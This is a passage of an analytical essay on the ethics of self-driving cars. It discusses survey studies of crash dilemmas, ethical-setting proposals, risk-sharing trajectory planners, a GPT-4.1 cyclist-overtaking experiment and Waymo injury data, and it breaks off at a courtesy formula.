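Between June and November 2015, Bonnefon and colleagues ran six online surveys with a total of 1,928 US residents, who were recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and paid 25 cents each. In the first survey, 76 per cent thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. On a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), their median rating for the most moral programming was 85. The second survey varied the number of pedestrians from 1 to 100. Only 23 per cent approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, and approval rose with the number saved.

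In the third survey, people imagined themselves in the car, in some versions with a relative or co-worker. They still rated the sacrifice above the midpoint of the moral scale when a relative was on board. But their median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them and the relative was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for one that would protect them. In the fourth survey, participants divided 100 points among different kinds of programming. They gave the car that killed its passenger to save ten people a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for others to have, but 33 as a car to buy.

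Respondents' support for legally enforcing the sacrifice stayed below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario of the fifth survey. In the sixth, their median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 if the government did not regulate how it behaved in a crash and 21 if the government required it to minimise deaths.

The gap between approving and buying appears in several differently worded surveys, so it is unlikely to be an accident of phrasing. Its size is less certain. Participants were predicting whether they would buy a car that was not yet on sale, just after reading a scenario in which they died in one, and Bonnefon and colleagues warn that attitudes to such a new issue may not last. The format also matters. When Tolmeijer, Arpatzoglou and colleagues (2023) added time pressure and a third option in *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, they got different results.

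### The social dilemma

Bonnefon and colleagues call this pattern a social dilemma: everyone gains if all cars minimise deaths, but each person gains by riding in an exception. A simple model shows how. Suppose every unavoidable crash sets one occupant against five pedestrians, and everyone is equally likely to be in any of the six positions. Call a person's yearly chance of being the occupant 1 unit. The chance of being one of the pedestrians is then 5 units. A person's total risk of dying depends on their own car and everyone else's:

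| | All other cars minimise deaths | All other cars protect occupants |
|---|---|---|
| Own car minimises deaths | 1 | 6 |
| Own car protects its occupant | 0 | 5 |

A car that puts its occupants first lowers its owner's risk by one unit, whatever the other cars do. But if everyone buys one for that reason, everyone's risk is 5 units instead of 1. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue that letting people choose their own ethics setting would probably create this dilemma, and that one mandatory setting that minimises risk would be in people's own interest, even though it might sometimes sacrifice them.

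The self-interest argument for a mandatory rule that cars minimise deaths is strongest for people who spend time both inside and outside cars. Someone who is on foot a tenth as often as the average person, for example, would face 0.5 units of risk if all cars protected their occupants and 1 unit if all cars minimised deaths. The rule would make the roads safer overall but leave this person worse off, so its defenders need to appeal to fairness as well as self-interest.

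A mandatory rule could also delay the adoption of self-driving cars by putting people off them. If the cars were safer than human drivers, that delay could cause more deaths than the rule prevented. Suppose the rule saved ten lives a year in unavoidable crashes but delayed the cars by a year in which they would have prevented 1,000 deaths. It would take a century to make up the loss. Nobody knows how long the delay would be, since the only evidence is what people said in surveys in 2015. Those surveys also asked about buying a car, whereas someone who hails a robotaxi chooses a company, whose fleet probably has one policy for everybody, and may never think about how the car would behave in a crash.

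### The ethical knob

Contissa and colleagues explore the opposite solution, a control that lets the passenger choose an altruistic setting that favours people outside, an impartial one that minimises deaths, or an egoistic one that favours the passenger. Millar had similarly argued that designers should leave such choices to users where they reasonably can.

One argument for the knob is legal. Many legal systems have a defence of necessity, which can excuse people who cause proportionate harm to escape a serious danger they did not create. A human driver who stays on course and kills several pedestrians to save his own life might rely on it. A programmer who made the same choice months earlier was in no danger, and Contissa and colleagues doubt that any jurisdiction would accept programming a car to kill many people to save one. If the passenger sets the knob, the person choosing is also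 the person in danger, so the defence might apply again, though the passenger could still have to pay compensation.

Because crashes rarely have certain outcomes, Contissa and colleagues also describe a continuous knob. It gives the passenger's life a weight x and an outsider's life a weight 1 − x. The car multiplies each weight by the probability of that person's death and takes the option with the lower result. With x at 0.6, suppose that swerving has a 0.5 probability of killing the passenger and going straight has a 0.9 probability of killing a pedestrian:

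- swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30
- going straight scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36

In this case the car swerves. If the pedestrian's probability of death were 0.7, going straight would score 0.28 and the car would stay on course, although an impartial setting would still make it swerve. Extreme settings give ugly results. If a passenger values his own life 99 times as much as a stranger's, his car will kill a pedestrian for certain to spare the passenger a 2 per cent risk. Contissa and colleagues want the law to limit how selfish a setting may be, and expect insurers to charge more for selfish ones.

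A limit would rule out the worst cases, but any knob with an egoistic setting would still let people make the choice that leads everyone to the bottom right of the payoff table. Higher premiums would discourage people from choosing that setting, but mainly those who could not afford them. *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* argues that cars should have no ethics setting at all, whether adjustable or mandatory. Nobody would then have to choose a rule in advance, but whatever the car did at the mouth of the tunnel would still favour either the child or the occupant.

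### The Mercedes-Benz remark

In October 2016, Mercedes-Benz appeared to choose a rule publicly. Christoph von Hugo, its manager of driver assistance and safety systems, told *Car and Driver* at the Paris Motor Show that if only one death could be prevented, the car should "save the one in the car". Morris (2016), in *Mercedes-Benz's Self-Driving Cars Would Choose Passenger Lives Over Bystanders*, reported this as a decision to sacrifice pedestrians if necessary.

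Von Hugo argued that a car should save the people it is certain to save, because crashes are so complex that if it sacrificed its occupants, nobody could know what would then happen to the people outside. This argument has some force when a well-tested safety cell protects the occupants and the effects on people outside are hard to predict. It has less force in the tunnel case, where the child will certainly live if the car hits the wall.

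The company quickly disowned the remark. Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians* printed a statement from Daimler, then the parent company, saying that von Hugo had been misquoted. Daimler said that neither programmers nor automated systems were entitled to weigh the value of human lives, that it had never made a decision in favour of occupants, and that choosing one person over another was illegal in Germany. According to Jalopnik, Mercedes also said that the magazine had left out some of his words. Auto Express' *Mercedes autonomous cars will protect occupants before pedestrians* gives a fuller version, which still includes the sentence about saving the person in the car, but in which he also says that 99 per cent of the engineering work goes into preventing such situations.

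In its statement, Daimler said what it believed it was entitled to do, but not what its cars would do. A car that brakes in its lane without comparing lives will hit the child in the tunnel if it cannot stop in time, just as a car programmed to protect its occupant would.

### The case against trolley cases

Many engineers and philosophers think trolley cases are the wrong starting point for this discussion, partly because they may hardly ever occur. *Never Mind the Trolley* (Himmelreich, 2018) argues that these cases rest on conflicting technical assumptions. A car moving slowly enough to make a meaningful choice can usually avoid the dilemma, while a car moving too fast to avoid it probably lacks the control to carry out a choice. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car stops in about 5 metres from 30 kilometres an hour, but needs about 55 metres from 100 kilometres an hour.

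Keeling answers with a case that does seem possible, in which a bus on a two-lane bridge swerves into the car's lane and the car must either brake and hit the bus or steer into the side of the bridge. With millions of cars on the road, even very rare events will happen to someone. He also argues that trolley cases would matter even if they never happened. He points out that no real gas is ideal, yet the ideal gas law is useful because real gases behave much as it predicts. Similarly, an artificial case can isolate one feature of an action, such as whether it kills someone or lets them die, and show that the feature matters morally.

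The comparison makes trolley cases look a little more reliable than they are. Physicists can measure how far a real gas departs from the law, but nobody can measure how far a moral judgement about an imaginary trolley departs from the right answer. The philosopher Peter Königs considers it more plausible that people's differing reactions to trolley cases do not track any morally relevant difference. If he is right, Keeling cannot draw moral facts from these cases as he hopes to.

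Uncertainty is a more serious problem. In a trolley case the car knows who will die. A real car has only estimates of where people are, how they will move and how badly a collision will hurt them. The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids hold that reasoning about risks is a categorically different activity from reasoning about known outcomes. Keeling replies with the standard formula for choice under risk, in which the car picks the action a with the highest expected value:

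EU(a) = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

Each p is the probability of one way the world might be, and each u is the moral value of the outcome of action a in that case. Sensors and forecasts supply the probabilities. Keeling says trolley cases help to settle the values, including whether killing is worse than letting die, and the expected value can't be calculated without them. This is a good answer for anyone who accepts the formula, but it is less useful to people who think everyone has a right not to be killed. They must still explain how small a probability of killing someone has to be to be acceptable, and cases in which deaths are certain can't settle that.

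Trolley cases also have one person deciding in an instant, while many people decide how a self-driving car will behave years ahead of any crash. Himmelreich concludes that society needs a political compromise between people who disagree, and that a correct moral answer would not be enough. Keeling agrees that the public must be able to accept the result, but argues that public preferences don't settle the question, because a majority might prefer something immoral. He notes that laws against theft and murder rest partly on moral arguments and still have public support. A driver who freezes and hits five people has failed to act, but Contissa and colleagues observe that a programmer who arranges for the car to go straight on has deliberately chosen that outcome in advance.

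Preventing crashes may matter more than deciding whom to protect in them. Keeling quotes Julian de Freitas and colleagues, who say that the main safety goal is to avoid harm and that thinking about trolley dilemmas is very unlikely to make cars better at it. The Tempe crash supports their view, because Uber's software never had to choose between two people's lives, and a car that had predicted the woman's path correctly could have stopped or steered clear. Keeling agrees that trolley cases will not improve a car's driving, but he uses one to question whether harm is all that matters. In his example, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd. If the car brakes, the motorcyclist will hit and kill several pedestrians. If it accelerates into the motorcyclist, only the motorcyclist will die. A car programmed only to reduce harm would have to accelerate, which few people would want.

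Keeling concedes most on how to use the answers to trolley cases. Leben's rule and others like it take a list of people and their chances of survival and return an action. Real cars seldom have such a list, and a neural network trained on examples does not work through explicit rules. Keeling considers this a decisive objection to using trolley cases as instructions for a car. He would use them to work out what makes an action right, and leave engineers, philosophers and others to design systems that meet that standard. This is a modest but defensible role for trolley cases, which would test principles but leave most of the work of applying them still to do.

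### Braking as the default

According to Hölzer's review, Paulo and Kirchmair argue in *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (2025) that the public has to decide whom cars should save, and that regulators should combine moral theory with data on public opinion. They think a car may swerve to save a larger group, but may not use someone as a means of rescue. In their example, an empty self-driving car with failed brakes is heading for five pedestrians. Steering a small car with one passenger into its path would save the five, but they consider this as wrong as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley.

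Hölzer, who wrote the review as a doctoral researcher and also works on the ethics of automated driving for Mercedes-Benz, objects that the book relies on industry promises about what cars will be able to detect. He says current systems cannot reliably detect a person's age or social status and cannot always tell how many people are in front of them. A rule to save the greater number is therefore of little use when a group is partly hidden and the car cannot count the people in it.

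Hölzer also questions one of the book's main pieces of evidence. Paulo and Kirchmair regard the preference for saving more lives as perhaps their most important finding. They cite Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray's smaller follow-up to the Moral Machine, a worldwide online survey of crash preferences. Bigman and Gray let participants ask for equal treatment instead of choosing a side. With that option, the share who would save people of high social status fell from 79.7 to 12.7 per cent. Paulo and Kirchmair report that 81.6 per cent still wanted to save as many lives as possible and 17.9 per cent preferred equality. Hölzer reads the study's supplementary data as showing these two figures reversed. If he is right, most participants preferred not to count lives when given the option, and the case for a public mandate to swerve is much weaker.

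Hölzer proposes that a car should brake and stay in its lane by default. Physics partly supports this, because a tyre has limited grip to share between braking and turning. A car that uses 60 per cent of its grip to turn has at most 80 per cent left for braking. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory*, concludes that braking in a straight line is always the least risky choice in a trolley-style dilemma, given how little the car can know.

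That conclusion does not hold in every emergency. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car accelerating sideways at 7 metres per second squared moves two metres across the road in roughly 21 metres of travel, well under half its stopping distance. If the next lane is empty, swerving can save a life when braking cannot. As Hölzer summarises UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, a car may swerve only if doing so is at least as safe as braking for its occupants and other road users, does not cause a collision with anyone in its new path, and does not force another vehicle to brake harder than it can manage.

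Hölzer argues that braking is also fairer than swerving, because most such dilemmas would begin with someone breaking the law, and swerving could kill a person who had obeyed it. This is persuasive when swerving would endanger a passer-by on the pavement, but harder to accept when the person in the car's path is a child who has tripped, or a motorcyclist whom another driver has knocked into the road. A braking rule leaves the remaining danger with whoever is already in front of the car, whether or not they are to blame. Hölzer presents the rule as the right response until cars can manage the uncertainties of swerving.

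Better sensors would not remove the conflict, because the regulation's first condition can be read in two ways. Suppose that swerving would cut a pedestrian's risk of death from 50 per cent to zero but raise the occupant's from zero to 1 per cent. If the manoeuvre has to be at least as safe for each person separately, the car must stay in its lane. If it only has to be at least as safe for everyone taken together, the car may swerve, and somebody has to decide how to weigh the added risk to the occupant against the reduced risk to the pedestrian.

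## Sharing risk in ordinary driving

A car can put one person's safety ahead of another's without crashing. Each time its software chooses a speed, a following distance or a position in the lane, it makes injury slightly more likely for some people and slightly less likely for others. These differences hardly matter on a single trip, but they add up when a company applies the same choice across a fleet. If a certain way of passing cyclists adds a one-in-a-million chance of hitting one, a driver who passes 1,000 cyclists a year has about a 5 per cent chance of causing an extra collision in fifty years. A fleet that passes ten million cyclists a year will cause about ten extra collisions every year.

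Himmelreich recommends studying mundane situations like these instead of trolley cases. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) do this in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, using the example of a crosswalk that the car cannot see clearly. Slowing down protects a pedestrian who might be there but delays everyone behind. Noah Goodall argued for a similar change of subject in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2016). Thinking about risk has the advantage of covering all driving, including unavoidable crashes, which are the extreme case in which every option endangers somebody.

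### Speed, gap and lane position

Suppose a child steps out ten metres ahead of a car on a 200-metre street lined with parked vehicles, and the car immediately brakes at 7 metres per second squared. From 30 kilometres an hour, it stops after 5 metres. From 50, it is still travelling at about 26 kilometres an hour when it reaches the child. Driving the whole street at 50 instead of 30 saves the occupants about ten seconds per trip, but it exposes anyone on foot to extra risk every time, including on the thousands of trips when nobody steps out.

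People's interests conflict less over the gap to the vehicle in front. At 50 kilometres an hour, lengthening it from one second to two puts another 14 metres between the car and a motorcyclist ahead. If the rider falls, the car has more room to stop, which is safer for its occupants too. But other drivers tend to merge into a long gap, and each time the car has to drop back, which delays the people behind it.

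A car shifts risk from one person to another most directly through its lane position. A car that leaves a cyclist 1.5 metres of room instead of 1 metre is half a metre nearer to the oncoming traffic. If it hit the cyclist, its occupants would probably be unhurt, but in a head-on collision with a lorry they would suffer most of the injuries. The wider pass therefore reduces the risk to the cyclist and increases it for the occupants and anyone coming the other way.

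### Putting a number on each person's risk

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that calculates these transfers and is designed to make them fair. The three worked at the Technical University of Munich, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published their paper in 2023. Their planner scores a list of candidate trajectories, like the planners described earlier, but it estimates a separate risk to every road user for each trajectory. Risk is again the probability of a collision, p, multiplied by the harm to that person, H, which ranges from 0 for none to 1 for the greatest possible. A 3 per cent chance of a collision with a harm of 0.2 is therefore a risk of 0.006.

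The planner finds p using a neural network that forecasts each road user's movements. Each forecast consists of a most likely path and a bell-shaped spread of possible positions around it. The planner uses this to calculate the chance that the car and the road user will be in the same place at the same time. This calculation does not account for errors in the car's own sensing or steering.

To find H, the planner first estimates how much the collision would change each party's speed, because a sudden change of speed is a large part of what injures people. For road user A in a collision with B, the change is

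Δv = m_B / (m_A + m_B) · √(v_A² + v_B² − 2·v_A·v_B·cos α)

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions of travel. The square root gives their speed relative to each other. Suppose a 1,500-kilogram car doing 50 kilometres an hour hits a cyclist from behind. The cyclist is doing 15 kilometres an hour and weighs 90 kilograms with the bicycle. The cyclist's speed changes by 33 kilometres an hour and the car's by 2. If the car had been doing 30, the cyclist's speed would have changed by only 14.

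A second formula converts the change in speed into harm:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁·Δv − c_area))

This is an S-shaped curve that rises towards 1 as Δv increases, and c_area accounts for which part of the vehicle takes the impact. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the coefficients to American crash records, using the probability of serious injury as their measure. They fitted one curve for people inside vehicles and another for unprotected people such as cyclists. They deliberately left out age, gender and quality of life, and did not try to rank death against a lifelong injury.

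They regard the probabilities as mainly technical and think the estimate of harm raises the ethical questions. But a forecast can also be unfair if the network is regularly overconfident about where cyclists will go.

The chance of a collision changes along a trajectory. The planner uses the highest value of p · H at any moment as that person's risk, because adding the values from every moment would count the same possible crash many times.

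### A limit and four costs

Before comparing costs, the planner rules out any trajectory that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk, as long as a safer one exists. In one illustration, overtaking some cyclists would exceed the limit, so the car stays behind them. The limit cannot be zero, because a car cannot move without some risk. Geisslinger and colleagues argue that speed limits and rules on safe distances already set such a limit implicitly, and that stating it as a number would allow a public debate about how much risk people will accept in exchange for mobility. They don't propose a number.

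If no trajectory meets the planner's requirements, it ignores comfort and travel time and minimises the cost of risk alone until an acceptable trajectory becomes available. Otherwise it adds the costs of discomfort and delay to the cost of risk, which has four parts:

| Cost | How the planner calculates it | What it discourages |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk, J_B | Average of everyone's risk | Danger to people overall |
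| Equality, J_E | Average difference between any two people's risks | Loading risk onto one person |
| Worst-off, J_M | Greatest harm anyone could suffer, raised to the power γ | Severe injuries, however unlikely |
| Responsibility, J_R | Sum of each person's risk multiplied by their responsibility, r | Nothing; it is a deduction |

The planner combines them with weights:

J_risk = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − w_B·J_R

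The preprint misprints the last cost as J_B, which would cancel the first term, but the accompanying text makes clear that J_R is meant.

The equality cost is included because the lowest average risk can still leave one person in great danger. The worst-off cost is included because a likely bruise and an unlikely death can have the same risk. It draws on Rawls, as does Leben's rule for unavoidable crashes, but Leben compared people's chances of dying, whereas this cost ignores probability. The power γ, which is at least 1, shrinks the result to compensate for that omission.

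The responsibility cost makes the planner give less weight to a person's risk if they helped create it. Geisslinger and colleagues assign responsibility on three grounds. The first is breaking a traffic rule. The second is using a motor vehicle, which brings more danger into traffic than a bicycle does, so motorists carry a little responsibility however well they drive. The third is having had more room to avoid the collision, as the driver behind usually has in a rear-end crash. The researchers hope the cost will discourage pedestrians from stepping out in front of self-driving cars knowing the cars will stop, but they admit the software cannot tell a careless pedestrian from one fleeing danger.

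The preprint's definition of this cost is also flawed, because J_R is a sum while J_B is an average. With two people involved, J_B includes half of each person's risk. If one of them has a responsibility of 0.8, the formula deducts 0.8 of that person's risk, so the car can lower the combined value of these two costs by putting that person in more danger. Geisslinger and colleagues intend to rule this out, and dividing J_R by the number of people would do so.

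### Two ways past a cyclist

Suppose a car can pass a cyclist closely (plan A) or swing out further towards oncoming traffic (plan B). The risks below are far higher than in real driving, to keep the arithmetic readable.

| | Occupant's risk | Cyclist's risk | Average | Difference | Average plus difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.0035 | 0.005 | 0.0085 |
| Plan B | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0 | 0.004 |

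The car chooses A if it considers only average risk, and B if it gives the equality cost the same weight. It chooses B whenever the equality cost has more than a tenth of the weight of average risk, because at exactly a tenth, A's total (0.0035 plus a tenth of 0.005) equals B's total of 0.004.

Plan B lowers the cyclist's risk by 0.002 but raises the occupant's by 0.003, so over many such passes it would injure more people. Someone who wants as few injuries as possible should prefer A. The argument for B is that the cyclist gains nothing from the occupant's faster trip, yet under A bears six times the occupant's risk.

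The equality cost is harder to defend when nobody gains from it. A plan C that gave both people a risk of 0.006 would have an average of 0.006 and a difference of zero. At equal weights its cost would be 0.006, lower than the 0.0085 for plan A. If A and C were the only options, the car would choose C, which is six times as dangerous for the occupant as A and no safer for the cyclist. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. With two people, it applies whenever equality has more than half the weight of average risk. If the costs of delay and discomfort steered the car away from such a plan, it would be by luck.

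Adding the worst-off cost can reverse the result again. Suppose the greatest possible harm is 0.2 under A, from clipping the cyclist, and 0.3 under B, from a head-on collision. With all weights equal and γ at 1, the worst-off cost is 0.1 lower for A, which far outweighs B's advantage of 0.0045 on the other two costs. A still has the lower total cost when γ is 4, but B does when γ is 5. Equal weights therefore do not give the principles equal influence, and an obscure exponent can matter more than any of the weights. A maximum acceptable risk of 0.005 per person would settle the choice more simply, by ruling out A.

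### The Munich simulations and their critics

Geisslinger and colleagues tested their planner in 2,000 simulated scenes, some recorded from real traffic and others designed to be dangerous. The scenes covered cities, country roads and motorways in several parts of the world. The researchers gave all the principles equal weight and compared their planner with a selfish planner, which minimised only the risk to its own car, and a standard planner, which took no account of risk.

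Most risks were close to zero under all three planners, so the comparison used the 100 highest for each group of road users. Occupants of the ethical planner's car faced about the same risk as occupants of the selfish planner's car, while people outside it, especially pedestrians and cyclists, faced much less. The risk to pedestrians and cyclists fell by more than the risk to occupants rose, but it was still higher than the occupants' risk because a collision hurts pedestrians and cyclists more.

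However, these are the planner's own estimates, and a planner designed to minimise them should do well on them. The simulated accidents are a more independent check, and there the advantage was weaker, with similar total harm to people outside the car under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents. That may be right, but the simulations still show only that the planner can redistribute estimated risk. They don't yet show that it would spare people outside the car from injury.

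The simulated road users also followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car, so Geisslinger and colleagues switched off the responsibility cost. The most contentious of their principles therefore remains untested. A university press release carried by Presseportal announced that road tests would follow, using a research vehicle called EDGAR.

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the planner in the same journal, in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to the summary by Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, Kirchmair and Paulo found a lack of transparency about how the designers choose ethical principles and resolve conflicts between them, and about how the resulting decisions fit the law and public expectations. Geisslinger and colleagues do not appear to have published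 a reply.

The cyclist example supports the complaint about conflicts. One plan is better on average risk and the other on equality, and the principles themselves give no way to choose between them. Such conflicts are acceptable because weights can settle them, but somebody has to justify the weights. Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights only as an illustration. They want society to agree on the real ones, which might differ between countries or even individuals, and planned to ask road users about their preferences. Their method at least lets people see the disagreement, which they couldn't do if the same priorities were hidden in a neural network.

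### Risk as other road users see it

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that existing planners estimate risk only from the car's own point of view. Suppose a self-driving car overtakes through a slower vehicle's blind spot and pulls in ahead. The car has tracked the other vehicle and estimates a low risk of collision. But the other driver has not seen the car, cannot predict what it will do, and may react badly when it appears.

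Their claim that the Munich planner overlooks such differences entirely is only half right. The planner's harm model predicts very different injuries for a cyclist and a car's occupant in the same collision. But the planner uses only the car's own forecast of where others will go, so it does not account for the possibility that they are much less sure where the car will go.

Tolksdorf and colleagues built a planner that can minimise any of three costs. The egoistic cost is the car's risk from other road users, averaged over those road users and summed over the next few seconds. The altruistic cost is the risk that the car poses to each of them, estimated from their point of view. The collective cost is half the sum of the two:

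J_collective = (J_egoistic + J_altruistic) / 2

The planner balances whichever cost it uses against staying on its path and keeping to its target speed. To estimate the altruistic cost, it assumes that others expect the car to follow its actual plan but are somewhat uncertain that it will. There is no good model of how uncertain people are about a particular car, so the researchers set the level of uncertainty by hand to low, moderate or high.

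They ran 683 scenes: 547 at T-junctions, 71 where lanes merge and 65 recorded on an American motorway. Compared with the egoistic car, the collective car accepted 7.5 to 8.7 per cent more risk for itself and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. In one junction scene, the egoistic car turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the collective car stopped and let it pass.

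The collective car could consider others and still drive assertively. In one merging scene, it accelerated into a narrow gap when other drivers could predict its movements well, but slowed down and took a larger gap further back when they were less certain. This is sensible, because a quick merge puts other drivers in less danger if they can see what the car is about to do.

The purely altruistic car produced the highest total risk of the three. It exposed itself to much more danger but did not make other people consistently safer than the collective car did. At T-junctions, it covered less ground than the egoistic car and stayed closer, on average, to the nearest other vehicle. A collision usually involves someone else too, so a car that neglects its own safety can endanger the people it is meant to protect.

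Part of that result may come from the simulation. As in the Munich study, the other vehicles did not react to the car, so nobody braked for it when it waited in an awkward place. Four-fifths of the scenes were T-junctions, and most of the encounters were with other vehicles, so it is unclear how large the gains would be for cyclists. The percentages refer to estimated risk, not injuries. Both studies found that a small sacrifice by the car brings a larger gain for others, though each depends on its own model of risk.

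### Reasons for overtaking a cyclist

All these planners try to prevent injuries, but people on the road also care about other things. Suryana and colleagues at Delft University of Technology start from the idea of meaningful human control, which holds that a machine is under proper control only if its behaviour responds to the human reasons that would justify it, even when nobody is steering.

To study everyday scenarios, Suryana and colleagues interviewed 18 specialists in automated driving and sorted the specialists' reasons into 13 kinds, including safety, fairness, obedience to the law, efficiency and comfort. They then showed them a video of a self-driving car behind a slow cyclist on a road with a double yellow line, which forbids overtaking. The opposite lane was empty and the passenger had a meeting to get to.

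The questions were about what the car would do, but some specialists also said what it should do. Only one of them, the sole specialist in law, thought it should stay behind the cyclist. Several thought it should overtake despite the line, because waiting could make other drivers impatient, disrupt traffic and leave the cyclist stressed by a car that follows closely and never passes. The planner in the first worked example treated waiting as safer for the cyclist and worse for everyone in a car. These answers suggest that waiting is also bad for the cyclist in some ways, and gets worse the longer it lasts.

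The time at stake depends on the road. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025) describes a simulation in which a car took 35 seconds to reach its goal when it stayed behind a cyclist, and 18 seconds when it briefly left its lane to overtake.

In *Assessing the Alignment*, Suryana and colleagues turned such reasons into scores between 0 and 1 for three parties. A policymaker wants the car to keep to its lane, a driver wants to avoid delay, and a cyclist wants enough room and does not want a car following for long. The researchers compared four trajectories for a car behind a cyclist riding at 5 kilometres an hour: overtaking with a small, medium or large gap, and staying behind. With the three parties weighted equally, overtaking with the smallest gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest.

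The closest pass suits everyone best largely because the scoring formulas all use the same rate of decline, 0.2, for metres and for seconds. Passing one metre inside the cyclist's comfort distance lowers that part of the cyclist's score from 1 to 0.82. Following for five seconds longer than the driver or cyclist will tolerate lowers the corresponding score from 1 to 0.37. There is no natural way to equate a metre of distance with a second of waiting, and a different choice of rates could have favoured a wider pass. The formulas also omit the probability of a collision, so the cyclist's chance of injury affects the result only through distance.

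Suryana and colleagues add a balance factor to stop designers from ignoring anyone. It falls to zero if any party has no weight. But for any fixed set of weights, the factor multiplies all four scores by the same amount, so it cannot change which trajectory ranks first. Although designers can use it to spot lopsided weights, it does not protect the cyclist from a formula that undervalues room.

Another way to make a car respond to reasons is to state them in words. In *CARE-Drive*, Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026) gave the cyclist scene to three versions of GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model that accepts both text and images, and asked each for a decision 30 times per condition. Without further guidance, every version stayed behind the cyclist every time. The researchers then added the 13 kinds of reason to the instructions, putting avoidance of physical harm first and telling the models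 to weigh the rest against one another. When also told to reason step by step, the largest version overtook in all 30 runs, as most of the experts had recommended, while the smallest overtook in 8.

When there was an oncoming car, the largest version was more likely to overtake if that car was further away or if another vehicle was waiting behind. Telling it that the passenger was in a hurry made it less likely to overtake, which the researchers had not expected. The permitted length of the answer had a larger effect than either the passenger's hurry or the vehicle behind. With the oncoming car 8.5 seconds away, the model chose to overtake in 93 per cent of runs when it could explain itself at length and in none when it had to be brief, although the scene and the reasons were the same. How the model treated the cyclist therefore depended partly on an instruction about writing style, which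 is a poor basis for sharing risk. Newer models may be more consistent, but a developer would need to test for this effect before trusting one to weigh people's interests on the road.

### Injuries on real roads

Waymo's crash records are the best available evidence on how a large driverless fleet affects different road users. Turnbull (2026), in *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta*, reports the company's results for more than 271 million miles between September 2020 and June 2026. Waymo compared its cars with human drivers over the same distance in five cities, adjusting for the type of vehicle and road. Waymo also publishes how many crashes it estimates its cars avoided, and from the two sets of figures it is possible to work out roughly how many happened:

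| Injury crashes involving | Reduction | Crashes avoided | Expected with human drivers | Actual with Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 93% | 87 | about 94 | about 7 |
| Cyclists | 86% | 56 | about 65 | about 9 |
| Motorcyclists | 82% | 36 | about 44 | about 8 |
| All road users | 82% | 841 | about 1,026 | about 185 |

Hölzer warns that a fall in the total number of crashes can hide a shift of risk from people in vehicles to people outside them. The Waymo figures show no sign of such a shift. Injury crashes not involving the three groups in the table fell by about 80 per cent, so pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists have gained at least as much as everyone else. Waymo had only seven to nine crashes in each group, so a few more would noticeably change the percentages, and the order of the three groups means little. But Waymo found a similar pattern over an earlier 56.7 million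 miles, with reductions of 92 per cent for pedestrians and 82 per cent for both cyclists and motorcyclists.

Waymo produced these estimates itself, and the figures for human drivers come from police reports, which miss some crashes. There is some outside support from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers. According to Turnbull, it found in July 2026 that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind that drivers must report to the police. The results also apply only to the places where the cars drive, which Quartz (2026) describes as urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. They do not cover a narrow country road with a cyclist on it, the setting of many of the simulations.

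We can't tell from a fall in injuries, even a very large one, how a car weighs its passengers' time and safety against a cyclist's. A car that sees in every direction and never gets tired will hit fewer people with almost any weights. Geisslinger and colleagues found that planning with risk in mind lowered the danger to every group. Waymo's cars could have cut cyclists' injuries by 86 per cent while still passing closer than they needed to, or by delaying their passengers more than most people would think reasonable. Measuring how much room the cars leave cyclists, and how long they wait for enough room to pass, would help distinguish these possibilities, because a close pass that injures nobody doesn't appear in the injury figures.

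## Courteous driving

A self-driving car can inconvenience other road users without endangering them, for example by squeezing into a gap and making the driver behind slow down, or by hesitating at a junction until a queue builds up. Courtesy means avoiding inconvenience to others beyond what safety and the law require. Leaving a generous gap is both safe and courteous, but a driver who has to slow from 50 to 45 kilometres an hour for a merging car is inconvenienced without being in much danger. Courtesy also goes beyond the law, since a driver on a main road rarely has to let anyone out of a side road, and pushing in near the head of a queue is often legal.

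Timid driving is often discourteous, even though it can look polite. Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, describe automated cars that fail to yield when they should and fail to go when another driver has yielded to them. A car that sits still after someone has yielded to it delays that driver and everyone behind without benefiting anyone.

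### A formula for courtesy

Older planners predicted where people would go and kept out of their way. Newer ones also predict how people will react, so they can take advantage of the fact that a driver will brake when a car cuts in. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, noticed that this was making automated cars more aggressive, and proposed adding a penalty for inconvenience to the cost function:

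J = C_self + λ · max(0, C_human − C_baseline)

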